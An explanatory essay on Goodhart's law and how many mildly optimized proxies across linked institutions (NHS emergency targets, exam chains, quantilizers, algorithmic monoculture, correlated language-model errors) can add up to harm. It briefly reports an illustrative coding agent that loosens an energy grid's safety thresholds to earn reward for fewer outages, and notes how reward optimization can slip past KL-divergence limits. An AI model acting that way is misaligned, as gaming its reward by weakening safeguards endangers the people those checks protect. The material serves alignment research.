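# How many mildly optimized metrics across linked institutions can add up to serious harm

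## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the question of many mild optimizers

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, which is what an institution or the society it serves actually wants. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for prosperity. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to become a worse guide to the goal once people or machines optimize it by choosing whatever scores well. Most formal work on the law concerns one optimizer that strongly optimizes one flawed measure. Real societies contain thousands of institutions that each moderately optimize their own measure, and many of them use one another's measures as inputs. Whether these institutions can together cause as much harm as a single very strong optimizer is an open question in the study of finance,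 science, public services and, more recently, AI agents that act for organizations.

### An emergency department and its clock

A hospital emergency department aims to give ill and injured people the right care in time. No one can measure that directly, so in 2004 England's public health service, the NHS, began requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival (later 95 percent). The percentage of patients who leave the department within four hours is the proxy for timely, appropriate care.

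In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the usual reason for such substitutions: the things people value are complex and hard to measure, and a proxy lets them make decisions anyway. The English target supports a bolder defence, that a crude measure can guide people better than their own judgment. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the policy cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14 percent. According to an earlier summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), the economists studied 15 million visits from 2011 to 2013 and found that a visit was 2.5 times more likely to end in the ten minutes before the cutoff than in any other ten-minute window. They used the shape of that spike to estimate how long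 people would have waited without the rule. Under the target, doctors ordered more tests and admitted 12 percent more patients, at a cost of about $43,000 for each extra year of life.

So the spike came with fewer deaths, even though it looks like box-ticking. This result depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the target, and the economists warn that it may not hold for other time limits or penalties. Still, it fits a cruder comparison. *New Zealand's emergency department target* reports that waits improved dramatically in England but not in Scotland and Wales, where the target did not apply.

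### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Both versions conflate several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates them into four, all of which could occur in an emergency department.

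Regressional Goodhart arises because a score is part goal and part noise, so choosing the top scorer also selects for luck. The department with the best figure in the country this month is probably good, but it probably also had a quiet month. Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A department that climbs from 70 to 90 percent has probably cut idle waiting, but one that climbs from 98 to 100 may be hurrying out people who needed watching. Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy without changing what tied it to the goal. Short waits usually indicate free beds upstairs, but a manager who opens a holding ward next door shortens the recorded wait without freeing a bed. Adversarial Goodhart arises when other people with their own goals respond to the measure. Some English hospitals, for example,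 kept arriving patients in their ambulances so that the clock would not start.

That last example comes from Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, who studied a similar rule that New Zealand introduced in 2009, under which 95 percent of patients should leave the emergency department within six hours. They checked the records of four hospitals for signs of gaming. If staff wrote down true times, about one in ten of the patients with a recorded stay between 360 and 369 minutes should show exactly 360. At one hospital the share reached 24 percent in 2011. All four hospitals also developed a bulge of admissions in the last 15 minutes before the limit. The early gains were mostly better care, but gaming then grew as hospitals built short-stay units where staff could put patients who were about to exceed the limit, and more of the later gains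 came from bookkeeping.

Tenbensel and colleagues trace the worst gaming to the strategies of senior managers, but a proxy can diverge from its goal without anyone intending to game it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which reviews the formal literature, concludes that the gap comes from the proxy itself, whatever the optimizer intends, and widens with optimization pressure.

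### Weak pushes and strong ones

Optimization pressure is how strictly someone selects from a set of options ranked by a proxy. It can be counted in bits, where each bit halves the set. Keeping the top half is light pressure, at one bit, while keeping the top 1 in 1,024 is ten bits. A mild optimizer is an institution or agent that applies little pressure to its own proxy, and a strong optimizer is a single agent that searches very widely for whatever scores highest.

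A weak push on one metric tends to help and a strong one can hurt, as shown by an example from Neth, here with his two abstract values renamed to suit a hospital. Suppose a department's value is its speed plus its thoroughness, x + y, and its resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. It starts at x = 3 and y = 3, for a value of 6, which uses only 16 of the 20. Management then pushes speed alone. Speed can rise to 3.58 with thoroughness still at 3, for a value of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. After that, any further gain in speed reduces thoroughness. At a speed of 4 the value is back to 6. At the limit, speed is 4.25 and thoroughness is zero, so the value is 4.25, well below where it started.

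Neth takes the general result behind the example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Fully maximizing a proxy under fixed resources drives everything the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. Whether that is a disaster depends on the starting point. A department that started at 2 and 2 would end slightly better off, at 4.25 compared with 4. For real harm, Neth requires that something unmeasured is currently above its floor, and that life with it at the floor would be worse than life now. He adds that the theorem concerns the long run and doesn't specify how quickly the decline happens.

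In English emergency care, the neglected quantity may be how long patients wait beyond the four-hour target. PoliticsHome's *Why is patient flow so important to NHS emergency departments* explains that the standard gives a hospital little incentive to hurry once a patient has waited more than four hours. In September 2026 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* that the four-hour figure had improved gradually since 2022–23, while the share of people who wait twelve hours or more had tripled since before the pandemic. Those people are twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who wait two hours. A manager who watched only the four-hour figure would have seen the improvement and missed the rise in very long waits. The target is probably not the main cause of that rise, because full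 wards and delayed discharges lengthen waits whatever anyone measures.

Selecting harder on a proxy does not always harm the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and examine what happens to the goal as the minimum proxy score for selection rises. In the first of their four outcomes, the proxy stays informative however high the minimum is set. In the second, which they call benign, the proxy stops being informative but the goal still rises. The goal may also level off below its maximum (weak) or fall to its minimum (strong).

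How well a high score reflects the goal depends on how often the error is enormous. If the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has four times the variance of the error, about four-fifths of each extra point of score reflects the goal, however high the score. When huge errors are more common than huge successes, the highest scores come mostly from errors. If a few hospitals have a broken clock that logs every patient out immediately, the best figures in the country will come from those hospitals.

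In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a single AI agent that optimizes a proxy for its designer's goal. They prove that, under their conditions, an agent capable enough to maximize the proxy fully causes catastrophe unless the designer has put an impractical amount of information about the goal into the proxy. One of their illustrations is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law, that however little information the proxy carries, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree improves on the starting point. The catastrophe result depends on a strong assumption, which they relax only in one special way, that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the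 value of another.

### Do many mild optimizers add up to one strong one?

Goldilocks' law seems reassuring about ordinary institutions such as hospitals, banks and universities, which are not superhuman maximizers. If each stops well before its proxy turns harmful, one would expect the whole system to be safe.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a small model in which that inference fails. Each agent controls one variable and cannot see the others'. The shared outcome improves with the sum of all the variables until the sum reaches a threshold T, and past T the same sum becomes a loss for everyone. Suppose T is 100 and there are a hundred agents. If each contributes 1, the outcome is as good as it can get. If each contributes 1.01, the total is 101 and the gain becomes a loss of about the same size. No agent has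 come near the threshold by itself, and each has raised its contribution by only 1%. Manheim's real-world example is fishing, where each fleet sees only its local stock and the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large.

So serious harm is possible even if each agent shows restraint. Manheim argues that satisficing, or settling for a good-enough score, can keep one agent from accidentally optimizing too hard but does not protect against failures that come from interaction between agents. The model partly assumes its conclusion, because it makes all the agents' pushes add up on a single quantity, with harm rising abruptly past a threshold. How often real institutions push on the same quantity is an empirical question.

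Institutions are often connected through their numbers. Their proxies are linked when one institution's output is another's input, as with the four-hour figure for emergency departments. For March 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service, offered hospital organizations a share of £80 million if they saw 90 percent of patients at their major emergency department within four hours and kept twelve-hour waits under 5 percent, or if they improved the most. The times a nurse entered into a hospital system could therefore affect, some weeks later, where NHS England sent money. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the emergency doctors' professional body, described the scheme in *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) and noted that performance had dipped again the month after a similar scheme in March 2025.

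Suppose early clock-stopping makes one hospital's figure five points too good. That error may grow, cancel out or be caught. It grows if NHS England pays for the five points, an honest hospital across town gets nothing and learns to stop its own clocks early, and a planner who reads both figures concludes that the region has enough beds. It cancels out if other hospitals err in the opposite direction, so that the national average is about right and anyone who uses only the average loses nothing. Independent audits can catch it, as they did in England when they exposed false entry and exit times. In a market, a rival can also provide a check by winning the customers whom a badly measured firm serves badly. New Zealand had no independent check on recorded times, which Tenbensel and colleagues identify as the opportunity for gaming there.

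A crowd of institutions may also differ from a single strong optimizer because nobody plans the crowd's combined result. A strong optimizer searches over whole strategies, so it can combine a loosened threshold with a doctored safety test if the combination scores well. A thousand institutions, each choosing among a few options of its own, are unlikely to cause by accident a harm that requires many precisely coordinated actions. Other harms, such as overfishing, can happen without a plan.

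The institutions' goals also differ. A bank wants repayment, a hospital wants short waits and a finance ministry wants low spending, and these opposing pressures can limit each other, whereas a lone maximizer faces no such check. But if optimizing a proxy sacrifices what it leaves out, varied proxies protect only what at least one of them measures, and institutions with otherwise conflicting goals can all erode the same unmeasured thing. The National Audit Office reports that in May 2026 an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in the corridors of English emergency departments during any 24-hour period. It recommends, among other things, that the NHS include patient experience in its routine monitoring.

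Some writers on AI risk think many mild optimizers can add up to serious harm. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch have described futures in which many AI-run organizations carry the world away from human interests with no single culprit, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that misalignment can spread between economies, cultures and states. Others doubt it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts this view but adds that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new systemic risks. Manheim himself accepts the arguments that a single dominant AI is the more important source of existential risk.

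## When mild selection adds up

Mild pushes add up most simply when several institutions select, one after another, by the same score.

### Ten halvings in a row

Suppose 10,240 school leavers sit the same exam and then must get past ten institutions in turn, such as a college, a scholarship board and an employer. Each institution keeps the half with the higher exam scores from the people the previous one passed on. The first keeps 5,120, the second 2,560 and the tenth keeps ten. A single institution would have picked the same ten people by taking the top 1 in 1,024 at the start. Together, the ten institutions applied ten bits of optimization pressure, although each applied only one.

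Suppose the score is ability plus luck on the day, and the two are unrelated. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. The variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of about 14 points. On any bell curve, the top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1 in 1,024 averages about 3.37. So the first institution's intake averages 11 points above the mean score, and the final ten average 48 points above it.

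Half of that lead is luck. The first intake is nearly 6 points abler than average and nearly 6 points luckier, while the final ten are 24 points abler and 24 points luckier. Luck's share of the gain stays the same, but the amount by which the score overstates people's ability has quadrupled. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the real share of the gain also covers errors that depend on the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the real share is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 4 and b = 1, the real share is four-fifths if the errors are unrelated to the goal (c = 0), 71 percent if abler people tend to be luckier (c = 1) and 100 percent if less able people tend to be luckier (c = −1).

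In this case, ten mild selections had the same effect as one strong one, and the result was mostly good. The final ten are much more able than the rest, but anyone who takes the 48 points at face value loses out.

The accumulation depends on the institutions sorting the same people by the same score. If ten colleges each take the better half of their own separate applicants, every intake is 0.80 standard deviations above average, and adding more colleges doesn't change that. In a middle case, the same people go through ten institutions that rank them on ten unrelated qualities. About 1 in 1,024 gets through all ten, but the survivors are only 0.80 standard deviations above average on each quality, so no single error grows large. How close real institutions come to this middle case depends on how much of their error they share.

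Suppose a faulty scanner also gives five of the 10,240 papers a huge score, whatever the candidate's ability. Only five of the 5,120 people left after the first institution have faulty scores, so selection keeps raising average ability for some time. After the eighth, 40 people remain, and their average ability is about 19 points above the population's. That lead falls to 17 points after the ninth and 13 after the tenth, when five of the remaining ten people have faulty scores. An eleventh institution would keep only those five, whose average ability is no better than the population's. The ninth and tenth institutions made the result worse even though they selected no more strongly than the first eight, which improved it.

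### The quantilizer's guarantee in a crowd

At each step of that chain the share of bad scans doubled, which is the most it can grow when half the scans are kept. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this limit to design an AI agent called a quantilizer. It takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do in its place, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), guarantees that an agent drawing from the top 10 percent has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the ordinary distribution, and at most 100 times if it draws from the top 1 percent.

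A quantilizer with q = 1/2 takes each action in the better half twice as often as before and never takes the others. No action becomes more than twice as likely, so the expected harm can at most double. The design is attractive because this limit covers even harms that nobody thought to list. Among all strategies that obey such a limit, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score.

The total harm from many quantilizers depends on how their individual harms combine. Suppose a manufacturer's laboratory, a wholesaler and a hospital pharmacy each inspect every batch of a medicine, and each misses a bad batch 5 percent of the time. Each organization now picks at random from the faster half of its usual ways of inspecting. In the worst case, all the careless inspections were in the faster half, so each organization now misses 10 percent of bad batches.

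If every missed inspection costs a fixed sum, the harms add. The expected number of misses per bad batch still doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30, and it would double with three hundred organizations too. In general, if each organization's expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so does the total.

Harm to a patient is different because it requires all three inspections to miss the same batch. The change raised the chance of this eightfold, from 1 bad batch in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) to 1 in 1,000. With n organizations that choose independently, the chance that all of them miss the same batch can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^n. An eightfold rise is also the most that a single quantilizer could cause if it chose among whole plans for all three inspections and kept the top eighth. For harms that require every safeguard to fail together, bits of pressure therefore add up across institutions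 just as they did along the chain of exam gates. If each organization drew from its fastest tenth instead, each could miss half of all bad batches, and 1 in 8 would reach patients.

These figures are upper limits. If the faster inspections are no more careless than the slower ones, the risk does not rise. Long chains also start with a very low risk. Ten independent inspections that each miss 5 percent all fail together about once in 10 trillion batches, and if each miss rate doubles to 10 percent, they all fail together about once in 10 billion. The danger is greatest when there are only a few safeguards that each fail fairly often, or when a common cause weakens them all at once.

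The same multiplication happens when one quantilizer acts many times, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Even for a single choice, the guarantee depends on what the ordinary actions were like. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) splits the true value of an action into an explicit score and a hidden remainder. It assumes that people's ordinary behaviour involves only limited hidden loss, on the reasoning that a person who writes down a goal may forget some possible failures but ought not to forget the ones they often commit.

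Under that assumption, if the hidden part can only be a loss, no strategy has a better worst case than the right quantilizer. If hidden losses are small and hidden gains might be large, the agent may as well maximize its score. If both could be unlimited, only imitating ordinary behaviour keeps any guarantee, because a quantilizer may drop actions whose benefits the score misses. For instance, selecting the faster half of inspectors may exclude the one who rings the factory when something looks odd. Discussing teachers whose pay depends on test scores, Carey adds that nobody has shown why a group of people who face a metric would limit their gaming. If they all game it as far as they can, the "ordinary" distribution is already bad before anyone selects from it.

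### Thresholds that no agent can see

Harms that add up smoothly can also turn into a joint harm when their total passes a threshold. In Manheim's threshold model, a shared sum that no agent observes turns from a gain into an equally large loss at that point. In his model of group overoptimization, a metric matches the goal up to a level that the agents can exceed together but not alone, and works against the goal beyond it.

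With both limits at 100 and twenty agents, if each agent pushes 4, the total and the goal are 80 in either model. If each pushes 6, the total is 120, and the goal falls to −20 in group overoptimization and −120 in the threshold model. The goal is highest in both models, at 100, when each agent pushes exactly 5.

No agent could have found that out by careful testing. While the other nineteen push 4 each, they contribute 76, so the last agent could raise its push from 4 to 24 and see only gains. Each of the twenty could run this test separately and conclude that it could safely push six times as hard.

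A single optimizer that pursued the goal and had access to both the total and the threshold would stop at 100. It would do better than both the twenty cautious agents and the twenty eager ones because it has more information. Stronger optimization without that information would not help, since an optimizer rewarded for the total itself would go past 100.

Quantilizers do not protect the group either. With the same numbers, suppose each agent's ordinary push is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The total averages 80 and passes 100 about 3 percent of the time. If each agent instead applies one bit of pressure, choosing at random from the upper half of its range, between 4 and 8, the average push rises to 6 and the average total to 120. The total then passes 100 more than 99.9 percent of the time. Collapse becomes nearly certain even though no agent makes any of its own actions more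 than twice as likely. A single planner who applied one bit to the whole system, by drawing from the upper half of the system's ordinary totals, would pass 100 only about 5 percent of the time.

This supports Manheim's view that limits on each agent's optimization do not protect against failures of interaction. How much this matters outside the model depends on how suddenly the harm sets in. In the model, the goal drops sharply at 100. If it declined gradually beyond that point, a total of 120 would do little harm, and the agents might notice the decline in time to pull back.

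### When mildness protects

The exam chain went wrong only once there were scanner errors, and the theory of Goodhart's law gives the same dividing line. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the goal plus an unrelated error and examine how well the measure still tracks the goal among the top scorers. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the agreement fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. By their rule of thumb, if the error is a quarter as spread out as the goal, the measure stays useful until selection reaches roughly the top 1 in 3,000. Reaching that point takes more than eleven halvings, so a chain of ten mild institutions would be safe.

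The result is different when the error follows a power law, in which very large values are rare but not negligible, as with the sizes of cities or fortunes. If the goal is also bounded, it rises at first as selection increases, then falls sharply, and ends where it would have been without any selection.

Along the way, the measure starts to favour worse options. This happens because a poor option needs a bigger error than a good one to reach a high score, and under a power law, the bigger the error needed, the further the actual error is expected to exceed it. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where the goal runs from 0 to 1 and the pass mark is 2, the best options that pass have an average score of 2.67, while the worthless ones that pass average 3.33. Selecting again by score among the options that pass will therefore favour the worthless ones.

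From this they derive a limit on how selective it is safe to be. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49 percent, and at 0.99 at least the top 14 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. At a correlation of 0.9, each institution in a chain can keep half of its candidates and be within the limit if it considers only its own step. But two such steps in a row would need a correlation of 0.97, and ten would need 0.9999995.

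The limit is strict because the goal is bounded. If the goal also follows a power law but has a much thinner tail than the error, the trouble in the paper's example starts only after about 22 halvings. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure stays excellent.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for an agent that picks at random among all options above a pass mark. They suggest this as a model of a satisficer, which sounds like a mild optimizer. If the error's tail is heavy and clearly heavier than the goal's, raising the pass mark eventually returns the average goal value to its level without selection. If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit. Choosing at random among acceptable options therefore gives no protection when the pass mark is very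 high.

The evidence on whether real proxies have light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors is mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which score an AI system's responses so that training can favour the better ones. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat system looked close to a bell curve, and a deliberate search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing dramatic. These results are mildly reassuring about those models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, the errors are probably related to the goal, and heavy tails are common elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that feedback between an algorithm and its environment can itself produce power-law errors.

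How mildness is measured also matters. A common method in AI training penalizes KL divergence, an average measure of how far a system departs from its ordinary behaviour. Keeping only the better half of one's options gives a divergence of 0.69. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score have heavy tails, a system can raise its average score without limit while its divergence stays close to zero. Suppose an error that adds a million points to the score turns up once in 10^18 ordinary tries. A system that makes it turn up once in 100,000 tries adds 10 points to its average score with a divergence of only about 0.0003, which is more than two thousand times smaller than the divergence from keeping the better half. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 could make the same error at most twice as likely.

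A limit that weighs large changes in likelihood more heavily does better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that such a limit, based on a quantity called Rényi divergence, keeps the proxy's inflation finite. They also show that when a system draws n ordinary options and keeps the top scorer, inflation grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for bell curves and smaller for heavier tails. Going from the best of 2 (one bit of selection) to the best of 1,024 (ten bits) multiplies log n by ten. That raises the upper bound about threefold for a bell curve, but a hundredfold when θ is one half. So ten bits can be far worse than one even where the bound holds, and it does not hold for power laws, whose tails are heavier than those for any value of θ.

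Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on scores that they had stretched to create rare extreme values, because ordinary reward models looked light-tailed to them too. The proxy and a stronger reference score did not reliably rise together with the KL penalty, but they did so more steadily with the stricter penalty.

An institution still has to know when to stop. Goldilocks' law, the result from Marklund and colleagues that limited pressure on some proxy always helps, proves that a good stopping point exists but does not locate it. In the exam chain, the best stopping point was the eighth institution because the scanner had spoiled five papers. If it had spoiled eighty, the best point would have been the fourth or fifth, and nobody who saw only the scores could have told the two cases apart.

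Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build a policy argument on this. They reason that because the true goal cannot be written down, nobody can measure the tail of the error, and so nobody can find the breaking point in advance. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a set limit on optimization, for example stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. The first steps are sound, but their further claim that the harmful regime is a plausible default is weaker, because the theorems behind it cover particular distributions and measurements of reward models tend to point against it. A limit on each system would also fail to restrict the chain, because every institution keeps half and so respects any reasonable limit.

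A cap on the score itself does work across a chain of institutions. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Suppose the examiners cap the exam score at a level that only the top 160 papers reach, including those with bad scans. The first six institutions select as before, but the last four find everyone tied and have to draw lots. The final ten then include at least one bad scan only about 28 percent of the time, and their ability averages 17 points above the mean. Without the cap, five of the ten were bad scans and the average was 13 points above the mean. In a year when the scanner works, though, the cap lowers the final ten's average advantage from 24 points to 18.

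## When errors cancel and when they line up

In the chain of exam gates, luck accumulated because all ten institutions used the same score. Suppose instead that each institution sets its own exam, a candidate's luck in one exam is unrelated to their luck in the others, and the ten select the top 1 in 1,024 by average mark, which is as strict as before. Ability and the luck in any one exam vary as much as before. The people selected are then about 32 points above average in ability and 3 points above average in luck, compared with 24 points in each under the single exam. Selecting on a perfect measure of ability would raise the ability figure by less than two more points.

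Averaging is a poor defence against the faulty scanner, though, because one huge score lifts the average of ten. Requiring candidates to pass each exam separately works better. If each institution keeps the better half on its own exam, a candidate with one bad scan passes that exam automatically but still has to do well enough to pass the other nine. With separate scanners that each spoil five papers in 10,240, a candidate's chance of a bad scan on both of any two exams is about 1 in 4 million.

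### The averaging formula

Suppose n institutions each make an error with standard deviation s, and any two of those errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum has n terms of s² from the institutions themselves and n(n − 1) terms of rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

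The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second approaches rs² and stays there. With 1,000 institutions and r = 0, the typical error of the average is about 3 percent of a single institution's. With r = 0.2 it is 45 percent. Ten institutions would already have brought it down to 53 percent, so the other 990 add little. A million would do almost no better than a thousand, because the remaining error is common to all the institutions.

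The formula can also be read as a count of independent institutions, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At r = 0.2, a thousand institutions are equivalent to about five independent ones. Even at r = 0.01, they are equivalent to only 91. In the exam example, if luck were correlated at 0.2 across exams, perhaps because the same coaching company prepares candidates for all of them, the ten winners would be 30 points higher in ability and 8 points luckier.

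The formula covers errors that average to zero. If every exam overrates coached candidates by five points, the average overrates them by five points too. Averaging also protects only people who rely on the average. If one bank wrongly refuses an applicant a loan, another bank's mistaken loan to somebody else doesn't help that applicant, although the second bank may approve the applicant if the banks' errors are independent.

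### Distortions that offset each other

Errors can also cancel because they push in opposite directions, so correcting only one can do harm. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster made the general argument in their 1956 theory of the second best, which holds that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

The textbook case is a monopolist who pollutes. Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars. Each unit costs the producer $20 to make and costs the neighbours $40 in pollution, so the best output for society is 40 units, where buyers value the last unit at $60. A monopolist ignores the pollution but also holds back output to keep the price up. Its revenue from one more unit is 100 − 2Q, which equals its $20 cost at 40 units as well. Competing firms would sell until the price fell to $20, at 80 units.

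Buyers value the first 40 units at $3,200, and these cost society $2,400, for a net benefit of $800. Competition raises output to 80 units, which buyers value at $4,800 and which cost society $4,800, so the net benefit falls to zero. Charging the monopolist for its pollution also lowers the net benefit, because it cuts output too far.

| Market | Pollution charge per unit | Units sold | Net benefit |
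|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | none | 40 | $800 |
| Competition | none | 80 | $0 |
| Monopoly | $40 | 20 | $600 |
| Competition | $40 | 40 | $800 |

The two distortions match exactly only because of the numbers chosen. With a pollution cost of $10, breaking up the monopoly raises the net benefit from $2,000 to $2,400, and the change breaks even at a pollution cost of $20. O'Reilly's *Market Structure and Externalities* gives the general rule that a competitive market always produces too much pollution, while a monopoly may produce too much or too little. A reformer therefore has to know the size of the second distortion before correcting the first. Economists disagree about how much this should restrain piecemeal reform. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy in quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*,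 disputes this, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

Proxies can offset each other in the same way. For example, if some hospitals record waits as shorter than they were and others record them as longer, the average can still be about right. If an auditor then corrects only the hospitals that understate their waits, the average will be too high, and a planner who trusts it will build too many beds.

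### What makes errors line up

Institutions tend to make the same errors when they use the same data, buy from the same vendor, choose their tools by the same benchmark or run the same AI model. Examples from finance include credit-rating agencies that share a model of mortgage default and trading firms with similar strategies. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

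The obvious danger of institutions sharing an algorithm is that they all fail at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing can do harm even when conditions stay the same. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm, yet the total quality of their hires is lower than if both had used their own evaluators.

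The loss has two causes. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, when an independent ranking might have put someone better at the top. And when a firm hires first, part of its gain from a more accurate ranking comes at the expense of its rival, which has to choose from the remaining candidates. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop using it.

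The losses from sharing an algorithm are small in the worked examples. With three candidates and bell-curve errors, total quality can fall by about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the firms share an algorithm, compared with 0.552 when they don't. If the algorithm is much better than the human evaluators, everyone gains by sharing it. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and some kinds of error, a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

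The totals can hide what happens to individuals. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company trained models for its clients' positions, but twelve of the games were the same for every position. It also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried that result for most of a year into every application pymetrics screened.

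On average the models rejected 42 percent of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would have left about 3 percent without one. Part of the gap may arise because people who find a job stop applying, which leaves more rejected people among the frequent applicants. To avoid this problem, the researchers had the company run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But when the simulated applicants kept to jobs like the ones they had really applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

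Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection there was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers also did not test whether the games predict job performance, so the models may have been repeating either a mistake or a correct judgement about the same person.

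### How often AI models make the same mistake

Tests with known answers avoid that ambiguity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the models agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

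Some of this correlation may come from the questions themselves. If a question is hard or has a tempting wrong option, unrelated models will fail on it together. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two sources, adjusting for question difficulty, and much of the excess correlation disappeared or turned slightly negative. But they also found that when they fitted the adjustment to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked unrelated to one another, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. The method infers difficulty from the models' errors, so it can't distinguish a blind spot that all the models share from a hard question.

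Errors that coincide don't cancel in the averaging formula, whatever made them coincide. But which remedy works depends on the cause, because replacing one model with another may remove a quirk of training but will not make a question easier.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to AI judges, which are models that decide which of two responses is better. Ten judges built on five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Six of the strongest commercial models, tested on 400 pairs of responses, had a correlation of 0.44 and counted as 1.9 independent judges. Three of those six, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right about 92 percent of the time. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, but three equally accurate independent judges would have reached 98 percent.

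Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, averaging the three models cuts the typical error by about 8 percent, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by 32 percent. These models are now old, and the human figures come from different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

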